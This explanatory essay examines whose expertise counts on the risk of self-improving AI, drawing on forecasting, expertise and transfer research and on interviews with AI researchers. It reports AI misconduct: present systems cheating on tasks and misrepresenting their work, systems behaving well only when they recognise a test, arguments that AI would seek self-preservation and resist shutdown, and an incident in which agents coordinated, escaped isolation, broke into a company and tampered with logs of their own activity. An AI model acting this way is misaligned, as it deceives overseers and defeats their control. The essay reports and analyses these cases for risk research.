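# Who counts as an expert on the risk from self-improving AI, and how far expertise carries over from other fields

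## What is the claim about self-improving AI, and which fields does it draw on?

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves AI systems, and the improved systems carry out the next round. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that speeds up until capability rises far beyond the human level in a short time. Some researchers think that such a process could escape human control and end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Others reject the idea of an explosion, or accept it but doubt that it would end badly. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so nobody has the kind of expertise that a surgeon gains by performing an operation many times. The people who offer opinions on it come from machine learning, economics, philosophy and several other fields, and they disagree about whose opinion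 should count.

### Good's argument

The argument goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker. In a passage reprinted in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

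Most of the present worry about self-improving AI concerns that proviso. Good himself held, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), that human survival depended on building the machine early.

"Unquestionably" is too strong, because the premises give only one round of improvement, and an explosion needs many rounds whose gains do not shrink too quickly. If the first round adds 10 points to some measure of capability and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches 20 points, however long the process runs. The philosopher Toby Ord makes the repetition explicit by describing one system that builds a second, which builds a third, and so on. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly enough to include cases in which humans still do almost all the work and cases in which the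 gains quickly fizzle out. Someone who uses the term this way can agree that recursive self-improvement has already begun and still expect no explosion.

The term "intelligence explosion" is also ambiguous. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define it as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. This definition specifies how fast AI improves but not how capable it becomes, so two experts who give different probabilities for an "intelligence explosion" may have different events in mind.

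### Narrow and general AI

Narrow AI is built for one kind of task, such as playing chess or translating. A chess program can beat every human player and still be of no use for writing a better chess program. General AI can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people can. Surveys define it differently, and their results depend on the definition.

For most of the field's history, as Burden describes it, researchers trained a separate model for each task. A single language model, however, which learns to predict the next word in a text, can add numbers, summarise a report, answer questions or write an essay, depending on its instructions. Such models are hard to classify as either narrow or general AI, because they do far more than one task but still fail at things that people find easy.

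In Good's argument, the machine already surpasses people at everything before the intelligence explosion starts. In the recent version, a system only has to be good at AI research. Chan and colleagues think that companies may automate this work before most other work because it is largely digital, has many clear measures of success and could bring a large competitive advantage. AI research is still much broader than chess. It includes choosing worthwhile questions and noticing when a result is wrong, and it is an open question how much general ability those tasks require.

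### Five links from AI research to catastrophe

The claim that self-improving AI could cause a catastrophe is a chain of five claims, each drawing on a different mix of fields.

| Link | Fields that study it | Kind of evidence they have |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI can do AI research | Machine learning and software engineering; cognitive science and robotics, on how far machine abilities can reach | Tests on research tasks; companies' records of their own work |
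| 2. The gains feed back fast enough to accelerate progress | Economics of growth and innovation; machine learning | Historical data on research effort and its results; mathematical models of an automated laboratory |
| 3. The resulting systems pursue aims that conflict with ours | Decision theory, philosophy, machine learning, evolutionary biology | Formal arguments about goal-seeking agents; misbehaviour of present systems; analogies with evolved animals |
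| 4. People cannot correct them in time | Computer security, machine learning, decision theory, law and public administration | Security incidents; tests of oversight; proofs about idealised agents; experience with regulating other technologies |
| 5. The outcome is catastrophic | Biosecurity, computer security, political science, risk analysis | Past disasters and arms races; war games and scenarios |

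Researchers can test the claim about AI research directly. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. They also report that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their own work, and that GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Anyone with access to these systems can check both kinds of result.

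Whether the gains would accelerate is harder to settle, because no laboratory yet exists in which AI does nearly all the research. Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which better AI systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which then produces better AI systems. They also describe what could limit this loop, including the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and steps such as long training runs that take time no matter who supervises them. Similar loops have existed before without causing explosive growth. Better chips, for example, have long powered better tools for designing chips. Proponents answer that people did most of the work in those earlier loops, whereas AI would do a rising share of it here. Economists can work out what follows if that is right. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues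 (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a condition under which the growth rate itself keeps rising. An economic model alone cannot establish whether AI research meets such a condition.

The claim about conflicting aims relies less on measurement and more on argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal, so a system would not develop kinder goals simply by becoming more capable. He and Steve Omohundro also argued that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources, which Bostrom called instrumental convergence. Burden, who recounts both ideas, points out that much of this work assumes an advanced system would maximise expected utility, which is the value of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability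 and added up. Humans do not obviously behave like that, and it is unclear whether a generally intelligent machine would.

The machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio argues in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that switching the system off could fail if it gained power too quickly or too quietly, if copies of it were running elsewhere, or if people had come to depend on its services and resisted the shutdown. Chan and colleagues add that people who no longer take part in AI research would lose both the opportunity and the skill to spot its faults. They also describe a recent failure of containment. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 AI agents to work on hacking tests, each supposedly in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own activity.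 The incident is good evidence that isolation can fail with present systems, but much weaker evidence about whether people could recover control of a system far more capable than themselves.

Specialists have no case to study for the final step, from loss of control to catastrophe, but they can offer knowledge of particular dangers. Chan and colleagues give an example from biology. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. Chan and colleagues also list reasons for doubt. Systems could become superhuman in a few areas long before they do so in general, which would give society time to respond, and even a generally superhuman system would have to wait for experiments to run and for factories to supply materials.

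The probability of the whole chain is the product of five probabilities, each assuming that the earlier links hold. Someone who gives every link 80% gets a total of about 33%, while someone who gives every link 50% gets about 3%. A moderate difference in temperament thus becomes a tenfold difference in the total. The links are also not independent. Faster progress leaves less time for correction, so an expert who estimates the chance of correction based on today's pace will get too low a total. The chain doesn't cover every danger. Chan and colleagues also worry that a government or company could use an intelligence explosion to seize power, which would require only that the machines follow orders.

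### Whose expertise do the probabilities need?

Bengio splits the risk differently, in a poll that he proposes for AI and policy experts. They are to estimate four probabilities, on the assumption that society and regulation stay broadly as they are:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI system at a cost that a midsize company could afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately instruct such a system to do something catastrophic.
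- C: given A, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong drive to preserve itself.
- D: if A happens and then B or C, existing defences will protect us anyway.

The approximate risk is then

P(A) × (1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))) × (1 − P(D)).

The middle factor is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if the two are independent. If A, B and C each have a 50% probability (an invented figure, for illustration only), the risk is about 4% when the defences have a 90% chance of working and about 19% when they have a 50% chance. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether hospitals, power grids and police forces would withstand an attack, which a machine-learning researcher has no special knowledge of. Bengio remarks that the exercise "requires background in multiple areas of expertise, not just in AI", and says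 he is not an ethics expert. Consistent with this, his co-authors on the paper by Chan and colleagues include the economist Anton Korinek, the philosopher Hilary Greaves and the legal scholar Christoph Winter, as well as many computer scientists. A team can assess more of the steps in the argument than one person can, though its members may still have to take each other's word for the parts they do not know.

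Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the founders of AI research, gave separate estimates for AI progress and extinction risk in an emailed interview, one of a series with AI researchers. His answers are a good example of why it helps to break a single estimate into parts. He disliked the phrase "human-level intelligence", so he instead estimated when machines will be able to do around 80% of human jobs as well as people or better. He gave a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. Once machines reach that level, he gave a 5% chance of superhuman intelligence within hours, 50% within days and 90% within five years. But he put the chance of human extinction this century as a result of badly done AI at 0.01%.

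Suppose extinction could come only through superhuman AI. Multiplying Nilsson's first two figures gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 that such AI would arrive. Dividing his overall estimate of 0.0001 by 0.81 gives about 0.00012, or a risk of about 1 in 8,000 once superhuman AI exists. That is close to his overall estimate of 1 in 10,000, so his doubts about whether superhuman AI would arrive barely lower it. The estimate is low because of the last three links. He must have thought it very likely that the systems would not turn against us, or that people would correct them, or that the damage would stop short of extinction.

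The calculation is rough. Nilsson's employment test is a weak measure of superhuman intelligence, and a machine that arrives in 2095 could do harm for only five years of this century. Nilsson was also asked for a conditional probability, the chance of extinction *given* badly done AI, meaning a general AI that can modify itself and that nobody has proved safe. His reply includes the phrase "during the current century", so it reads more like an overall probability. If he did answer the question as worded, 0.01% is already the risk once such a system exists, and the division is unnecessary. On both readings, his reassurance has the same basis, which lies mostly outside the work on search, planning and robotics that made him eminent.

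Whom to believe is a pressing question in 2026 because AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and Chan and colleagues take seriously the possibility that even AI research will be fully automated within a few years.

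## When does expertise give reliable judgement, and does it carry over to other fields?

Like Nilsson, anyone who judges the whole chain from automated AI research to catastrophe has to go beyond their own field. Over decades of research, psychologists have found that whether a specialist's judgement deserves trust depends at least as much on the task as on the specialist.

Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, define expertise as knowledge of a domain, gained through experience or training, that leads to superior and reproducible performance in it. They require performance because people can have credentials and reason coherently without it. An astrologer, for example, can reason consistently about the stars and still fail to predict anything. By this standard, nobody is yet an expert on intelligence explosions, though people can be experts on smaller tasks within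 the argument.

### What makes expert judgement reliable

Decision researchers long found experts' judgements to be biased, while cognitive scientists found that experts differed from novices in nearly every aspect of thinking. In *Competence in experts*, James Shanteau (1992) attributed this contradiction to the kinds of experts each group had studied. Decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had mostly studied people in static domains such as physics. Shanteau argued that competence requires a suitable task as well as knowledge, temperament, cognitive skill and good decision strategies.

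In one review of studies, livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and insurance analysts performed well, while stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts performed poorly. The experts who performed well tended to have tasks that repeat, feedback on their answers, material that doesn't change while they study it, and problems they can break into parts.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on when intuition can be trusted in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), although Kahneman had spent much of his career studying the errors of intuition and Klein had spent much of his studying people whose intuition works, such as fire crew commanders. They described skilled intuition as a form of recognition that depends on two conditions. The environment must contain regularities that make outcomes predictable, and the person must have the chance to learn them through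 long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, and researchers who questioned them closely found that they relied on cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

Bad feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and made his own predictions come true. His apparent success must have made him very confident, but Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor sign of accuracy, because a wrong intuition feels the same as a right one.

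They also found that most professionals are skilled at some parts of their work and unskilled at others, which they call fractionated expertise. Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists. An auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at noticing fraud. The same split probably exists in AI research, where a researcher can learn within days whether a new training method works but gets no similar feedback on whether people could control a superhuman system.

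The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this kind of long-range judgement in politics by following 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for about 20 years and collecting more than 82,000 predictions, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. As Jason Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*, they chose among three possible outcomes and barely beat a rule that gives each outcome a 33% chance. They were no more accurate in their own fields than outside them, but subject knowledge made them more confident. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton about his book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock said that events the experts rated 90% likely happened about 70% of the time. People who drew on many ideas did better than those who applied one big idea to everything.

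Kahneman and Klein went further than the evidence when they concluded from Tetlock's results that long-term political forecasting is impossible. Jason Collins points out that the experts clearly beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, so they must have known something useful. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. It found that specialists had beaten generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. Perhaps a weapons programme gives a specialist more to observe in advance, though a comparison of two topics cannot establish that.

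Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, but an expert can also work from a theory, and a good theory can predict events that nobody has seen. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, notes in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) that physicists correctly predicted the Higgs boson before anyone had observed one. The theory behind that prediction had already passed many other tests. Someone who forecasts an intelligence explosion from a theory therefore needs to explain what tests that theory has passed.

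### The five links compared

The table applies four of the conditions to each link in the argument.

| Link | Feedback | Repetition | Stable conditions | Problem divides into parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI can do AI research | Fast on short tasks, slow on the choice of research questions | Thousands of test runs | Weak: new models arrive every few months | Yes: coding, experiments, choice of questions |
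| 2. Gains feed back and accelerate progress | Some from past technologies, none from a fully automated laboratory | A few comparable cases | Weak: automation changes the process under study | Yes, in economic models |
| 3. Systems pursue conflicting aims | Plentiful for present systems, but tests can mislead | Many tests of present systems | Weak: behaviour may change with capability | Partly |
| 4. People cannot correct them in time | Good when a breach comes to light | Many security incidents, none with a superhuman system | Weak: attackers adapt | Partly: detection, isolation, shutdown |
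| 5. The outcome is catastrophic | Only on smaller disasters | None for the full event | Weak | Yes, by type of danger |

Researchers get the best feedback on whether AI can do AI research. A researcher who predicts that a model will fix a faulty program can find out the same afternoon, though judging whether a model chose a worthwhile research question takes much longer. Feedback on a system's aims is plentiful but could mislead, as the typhoid doctor's did. If a system behaves well only because it recognises a test, each success makes its developers more confident without making the system any safer. Security specialists learn a lot from a breach like the one at Hugging Face, but they get no feedback from breaches that nobody discovers.

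Experts have fewer repeated cases to learn from further along the chain. Developers can run the same test thousands of times, while economists have only a handful of earlier technologies to compare. Nobody can practise on human extinction, and experience with epidemics or power cuts gives practice only with events that could be part of it.

None of the links has stable conditions. Even knowledge of what today's models can do goes out of date quickly, and the claim about acceleration is a prediction that conditions will change. An economist who estimates how effort turned into results in human research has to assume that the same relationship will hold when machines do the research.

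Encouragingly, most of the links divide into parts that people can test separately. Expertise can help even when the parts are not tidy. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics* describes an experiment that compared experts with novices on a problem with only moderate structure. The experts used fewer but more informative pieces of evidence, and their judgements were more accurate and closer together. They could do this because they knew which evidence mattered, whereas specialists still disagree about which evidence matters in the later links of the AI argument.

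On these criteria, experts deserve most trust on the claim that AI can do AI research and least on the final step to catastrophe. The claims about aims and correction fall in between, and the evidence on them is much better for present systems than for superhuman ones. The claim about acceleration is hard to place because it divides well into parts but there are few cases to learn from. This ranking covers only how far to trust experts' judgement of each claim, and a claim they judge badly may still be very likely to be true.

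Even experts who are good at their work can be bad at forecasting progress in it. In 1989 David Levy asked participants in the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would defeat the human world champion, which happened in 1997. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the 43 people who answered named the right year. Thirteen named a year between 1992 and 1995, 28 named a year after 1997, including 11 who named 2010 or later, and one said never. Chess programs had improved steadily for two decades, and people who extended the trend came very close. The participants had plenty of feedback on chess programs but little on long-range forecasts about them. However, the right trend is easier to pick in hindsight, and AI research has no equally clear measure to extend.

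### Knowing a field without working in it

If nobody can practise in every relevant field, people have to learn from one another. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, distinguishes contributory expertise, the ability to do original work in a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss a field competently with its specialists without doing its work.

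Harry Collins had spent years among physicists who search for gravitational waves, and in 2006 he and his colleagues reported a test of what he had learned. He and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven questions about the subject, and nine researchers in the field tried to pick out the physicist. Seven could not decide, and the other two picked Collins. The test was small, and it measured whether he could give a specialist's answers to questions that specialists already knew how to answer, which is easier than judging a disputed new result.

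Interactional expertise still matters a great deal for the argument about self-improving AI. A philosopher who talks regularly with machine-learning researchers can learn which assumptions about goal-seeking systems they find unrealistic. A machine-learning researcher needs similar contact with economists before judging a model of economic growth. Collins and Evans hold that interactional expertise comes from long immersion in a community, and that reading its papers is a poor substitute because they leave out much of what specialists know about which results to take seriously. On their account, someone who has read widely about AI risk but rarely talks to the people who build AI lacks interactional expertise in building it.

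Collins and Evans also describe referred expertise, expertise from one field applied to another. The term comes from referred pain, such as leg pain caused by a back injury. Their standard example is the manager of a large scientific project who comes from a different science. The manager may not be able to do the new science, but knows how long experiments take and how technical disputes tend to go. An engineer from the nuclear industry might likewise know how organisations come to ignore warnings, without knowing how to train a neural network. That knowledge helps only if AI companies come to ignore warnings in similar ways.

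### Evidence on transfer

The classic evidence that expertise stays in its domain comes from chess. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master, a good club player and a beginner a board for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. When the position came from a real game and had about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly on the first attempt, the club player about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master's advantage disappeared. The master knew thousands of patterns but did not have an exceptional memory in general. The study had only three players, and Fernand Gobet and Simon later found that strong players have a small advantage on random boards too, but the large difference between real and random positions has held up.

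Larrick and Feiler regard limited transfer between domains as one of the main findings of research on expertise. "Domain" is a loose word, though, and psychologists argued for a century about whether skills transfer partly because they meant different things by a distant setting. Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci tried to fix this in *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?* (2002). They classify the distance between learning and use on six scales:

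- the field of knowledge;
- the physical place;
- the time that has passed;
- the purpose, such as study or work;
- the social setting, such as working alone or in a group;
- the form of the task, such as writing or speaking.

They also ask what a person learned, how the researchers measured success, and whether the person had to realise unprompted that the old skill applied. An economist who uses a growth model to study AI laboratories has moved far on the first scale and hardly at all on the others. But the economist still has to work out alone whether a growth model is the right tool, which is often the hard part.

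Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed studies of far transfer, the use of a skill or knowledge in a setting very unlike the one in which it was learned. Their *Do the Benefits of Chess Instruction Transfer to Academic and Cognitive Skills?* (2016) combined 24 studies of schoolchildren and found that chess lessons improved scores by about a third of a standard deviation on average. But hardly any of the studies gave the comparison group another new activity, so the children may have improved because of the novelty or the extra attention. Their *When the Music's Over* (2017) found an average effect of 0.16 standard deviations across 38 studies of music lessons, with smaller effects in better-designed studies. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019), which they wrote with other colleagues, combined the results of many earlier meta-analyses. Training on one memory task helped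 with similar tasks, but the effect on distant skills was about zero once they corrected for placebo effects and the tendency to publish positive results.

These results count against the idea that mastering one difficult subject makes a person generally better at thinking. They are weaker evidence about scientific judgement, because a statistician learns methods meant for many subjects, while a child who takes chess lessons doesn't learn a method for solving arithmetic problems. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988), Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Richard Nisbett tested graduate students at the start of their training and again two years later. Students of psychology and medicine, who often deal with uncertain evidence, became better at statistical reasoning about everyday problems, but chemistry students did not. So explicit methods can carry over to other subjects,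 at least when the training includes practice on cases with uncertain evidence.

A scientist's eminence should therefore count for little outside their field, though their skill in a specific method may count for a lot. A physicist can check whether the equations in a model of an intelligence explosion lead to the stated result. But skill with equations is not enough to judge whether the numbers in them describe a real AI laboratory.

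### Epistemic trespassing

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls it epistemic trespassing when experts in one field pass judgement on questions in another field where they lack competence. One of his examples in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019) is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and then promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for disease.

Ballantyne argues that competent judgement requires both the relevant evidence and the skill to assess it, and that trespassers, who judge questions outside their own field, lack at least one of these. They may also be unable to notice the lack, since recognising a bad argument in medicine takes some of the same knowledge as making a good one. Success in their own field makes this worse by giving them confidence they have not earned in the other. Given the evidence on transfer, Ballantyne holds that trespassers need a specific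 reason to think their skills carry over to the case at hand. Without one, they should be much less confident or suspend judgement.

Kahneman and Klein observe that weather forecasters and engineers usually refuse to judge matters outside their competence. They think these professionals learned the limits of their competence from clear feedback and direct consequences for error. People who forecast the effects of superhuman AI have had no comparable feedback or consequences.

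Some questions belong to several fields at once, and Ballantyne calls these hybridized questions. Whether self-improving AI could cause a catastrophe is one of them. A machine-learning researcher trespasses, meaning they judge matters outside their expertise, when they assess the economics, and so does an economist who assesses the security of a data centre. Anyone who estimates the overall probability of catastrophe trespasses on at least one field. If trespassing disqualified people, nobody would be qualified to answer the question, but governments and companies would still have to decide what to do.

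This reply works against a ban on trespassing, but it doesn't undermine Ballantyne's main advice, which is about confidence. If everyone who answers the question is trespassing, everyone should be less sure. Some trespassers are still better prepared than others. A person who works on AI security and has spent years talking to machine-learning researchers has far less to learn than a celebrated physicist who has just taken up the subject.

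Some people do cross into another field and turn out to be right. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez proposed that an asteroid had caused the extinction of the dinosaurs, a question palaeontologists regarded as theirs. His co-authors were his son Walter, a geologist who knew the rock layers, and two nuclear chemists who could measure the traces of iridium in them. The team therefore had the skills to produce its main evidence. Pauling's chemistry gave him no comparable way to find out whether vitamin C cured patients, which takes clinical trials.

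### The 95 predictions and the spreadsheet

A direct way to test whether AI experts know more about the future of AI is to compare their predictions with other people's. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried this in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), using 257 predictions made since 1950 that researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with abilities comparable to a human's.

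The predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, or the year by which the predictor gave AI a 50% chance of arriving. The paper then compares 62 predictions by experts with 33 by non-experts. Twenty-one of the expert predictions (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the non-expert predictions (39%). The graphs for the two groups looked almost identical, and both resembled a graph of 15 predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala found no indication that experts added anything to estimates of when AI would arrive.

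Four years later, Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column separating experts from non-experts. It did have a column for how each person had made the prediction, with eight possible entries, including "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016), she argues that someone mistook "expert authority" for "expert". Exactly 62 predictions had that label and 33 did not, which matches the 2012 paper's two groups. No other column could plausibly have identified the experts, and Sotala himself suggested that this mistake must have happened. Armstrong and Sotala both agreed that the finding rested on an error.

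The label seems to have meant that a prediction relied on an expert's unexplained judgement. It would apply to an expert who gave an opinion without reasons, or to a journalist who quoted an expert, but not to an expert who built a model. The paper had therefore put many experts in the wrong group. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks, Hans Moravec, Jürgen Schmidhuber and I. J. Good appeared in both groups, because they had made more than one prediction and given reasons for only some of them. The paper counted the AI researcher Marcus Hutter as a non-expert and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as an expert.

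Grace thought the labels had some value. Only about 10 of the 95 entries looked clearly wrong to her about who was an expert, though another 30 or so were doubtful for other reasons. But she hadn't checked everyone's background, and she judged the labels too unreliable to support a conclusion about experts. She didn't have time to repeat the analysis with a proper classification, but Armstrong supplied a rough one that sorts the predictions into four groups. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is another name for general AI.

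| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different. AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect AI in 10 to 25 years, and half of the people outside all three specialist groups expected it to take more than 75 years. Armstrong warned that the data were "incredibly sparse", so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

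Several of the paper's findings do not depend on the faulty labels. Predictions were commonly 50 years apart, so many must be badly wrong, though AI Impacts adds that they might still be informative taken together. People also tended to put AI about 20 years away, with 34 of the 95 predictions falling between 16 and 25 years, regardless of group. The data do not prove that this tendency is a bias. The popular theory that people predict AI will arrive at the end of their own lives still fails, because only 12 of the 55 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala could test fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

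The paper's argument from the psychology of expertise also still holds, because it doesn't use the spreadsheet's data. Armstrong and Sotala compared AI forecasting with the conditions that Shanteau, Kahneman and Klein describe and found that it failed most of them, above all on feedback. They also distinguished progress that needs only work and money from progress that needs new ideas, whose timing is much harder to predict. They recommended breaking forecasts into parts and making interim predictions that people can check.

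The resemblance to failed predictions was weak evidence from the start, because only predictions whose dates had passed by 2012 could have failed by then. That excludes almost everyone who expected a long wait.

The claim that experts and non-experts are indistinguishable is no longer supported, but the corrected figures don't show that experts are more accurate. People who expect general AI soon have more reason to start working on it, so the short timelines of AGI researchers may partly reflect who joins the field. AI Impacts guessed in 2015 that this selection effect could shift a group's median prediction by around two decades.

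## Are specialists in narrow AI and machine learning authorities on self-improving AI?

Armstrong roughly separated AGI researchers from other AI researchers, and the two groups expected AI to arrive at quite different times. People were already arguing about whether that distinction should affect whom to believe. The argument began when an amateur interviewer emailed AI researchers and published answers that he and his readers found hard to reconcile.

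### Kruel's interviews

Between 2011 and 2013, Alexander Kruel published a series of interviews about AI risk, mostly on LessWrong, an online forum where many people take the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously. His username there was XiXiDu. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reproduces his email to researchers, in which he said that he was neither a journalist nor an academic and that he wanted to learn how academics saw the risk.

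He had no fixed rule for choosing people. He wrote to researchers with many citations, people with Wikipedia entries, people he found by searching for terms such as "reinforcement learning", and anyone his readers suggested. Most never replied. One declined as "a roboticist and not a futurist". Another approved of asking for probabilities, but only from experts who knew the subject, and did not claim to be one. The researchers most careful about the limits of their competence may therefore be missing from the published answers.

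Kruel asked when human-level AI would arrive and how likely badly done AI was to cause human extinction. He also asked how likely a human-level AI with a fast internet connection was to modify itself to reach massively superhuman intelligence within hours, days or five years. In later rounds he replaced "human-level" with professional competence in science, mathematics, engineering and programming. The table gives some of the answers on rapid self-improvement.

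| Researcher | Main work | Within hours or days | Within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pat Hayes | Knowledge representation | 0 | 0 |
| Monica Anderson | General AI | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Tim Finin | Semantic web | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nils Nilsson | Search, planning and robotics | 5% (hours), 50% (days) | 90% |
| Richard Loosemore | General AI | Near certainty, unless the design is poor | The same |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | Neural networks and self-improving programs | "High for the next few decades" | – |
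| Shane Legg | Theory of general AI | No figure | No figure |

Hayes worked on how to store facts in a form that a program can reason with. He said nobody had ever demonstrated useful self-modification. He thought a learning program remains the same program after it learns something, so it becomes better informed but not more intelligent. He called the idea of extinction through AI "ludicrous". Finin, who worked on making web pages meaningful to machines, put the chance of extinction at 0.1%.

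Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010. He expected a human team to take the first step beyond human level, after which the machine would probably improve itself. He thought this could happen very fast, or could be impossible because extra computing power might bring ever smaller gains in intelligence. He still ranked AI as his number one risk for the century. Asked about extinction soon after human-level AI, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

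Schmidhuber was far more confident about speed. In Kruel's *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he said some of his group's work seemed "almost there". He also thought attempts to allow only provably friendly AI would fail, because once somebody published a working recipe, many users would give such systems different goals.

The computer scientist William Uther, one of the sceptics, raised a serious objection when he asked why research laboratories had not already exploded in capability. A laboratory with 50 researchers can do more than one person can, and it can work on designing better laboratories, yet no laboratory has improved at a runaway pace. Another interviewee, J. Storrs Hall, offered an indirect reply when he suggested making 20,000 copies of a human-level AI and organising them like a large company. A laboratory cannot copy its best researcher overnight. Uther's comparison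 shows that intelligence working on its own improvement need not lead to an explosion, but it doesn't settle what would happen if the researchers were software.

### Are narrow and general AI different subjects?

Kruel's readers disagreed about how to interpret Hayes's dismissal. One took it as good news. Another replied that it might be bad news, since people who deny a threat do nothing to prevent it, but gave his answers little weight in any case. This reader argued that narrow AI is a completely different subject from general AI, and that experts notoriously overestimate how far their expertise extends into loosely related areas. A third objected that a worried answer and an unworried answer can't both be bad news, because if one would raise your estimate of the danger, the other has to lower it.

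The rule is correct, but it leaves open how much a reader should change their estimate. Suppose a reader puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. If a researcher would dismiss the danger 80% of the time when it isn't real and 70% of the time when it is, a dismissal lowers the reader's estimate only to about 18%. If the researcher would still dismiss an unreal danger 80% of the time but a real one only 20% of the time, the estimate falls to about 6%. Treating someone as an authority means believing that their answer would probably have been different if the facts were different. The dispute about Hayes was over which of the two researchers he resembled.

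One commenter, Steve Rayhawk, offered a specific reason to discount him. Rayhawk suspected that experts who saw no route to self-improving AI simply didn't know the formal models of general intelligence, and he proposed a question to find out. The models he had in mind included:

- Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every hypothesis a computer could express and gives more weight to simpler ones;
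- AIXI, Marcus Hutter's extension of that method to an agent that chooses actions to gain as much reward as possible;
- the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite would be useful.

Hayes told Kruel that he was familiar with Solomonoff induction, Hutter's work and the field in general. He considered them background theory with no direct relevance to AI practice, and he did not expect them to lead to a leap in general AI. He also said that general AI, as a separate field, had not achieved anything. He suspected that the field existed only because most AI experts found the "more hysterical dystopian AI futurism" implausible.

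So Rayhawk's explanation failed in the case that had prompted it. It also failed for Uther, who knew some approximations of AIXI quite well and concluded from all these models that AI is hard. Legg and Schmidhuber, who had helped to develop this theory, disagreed about how much anyone could say about the speed of self-improvement, so knowing the models did not lead people to a single view of the risk.

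Whether someone works on narrow or general AI doesn't explain their answers either. Anderson gave the lowest estimate in the table and Loosemore the highest, though both worked on general AI. Anderson held that the world is too complex for any intelligence to predict much better than people do, so extra processing power would bring little. Loosemore thought that once a machine matched people, its makers could simply run it faster. Pei Wang, who was building a general-purpose AI system, said he had seen no convincing case for rapid self-improvement. A handful of volunteers can't represent a field, but their answers show that people who work on general AI don't all agree.

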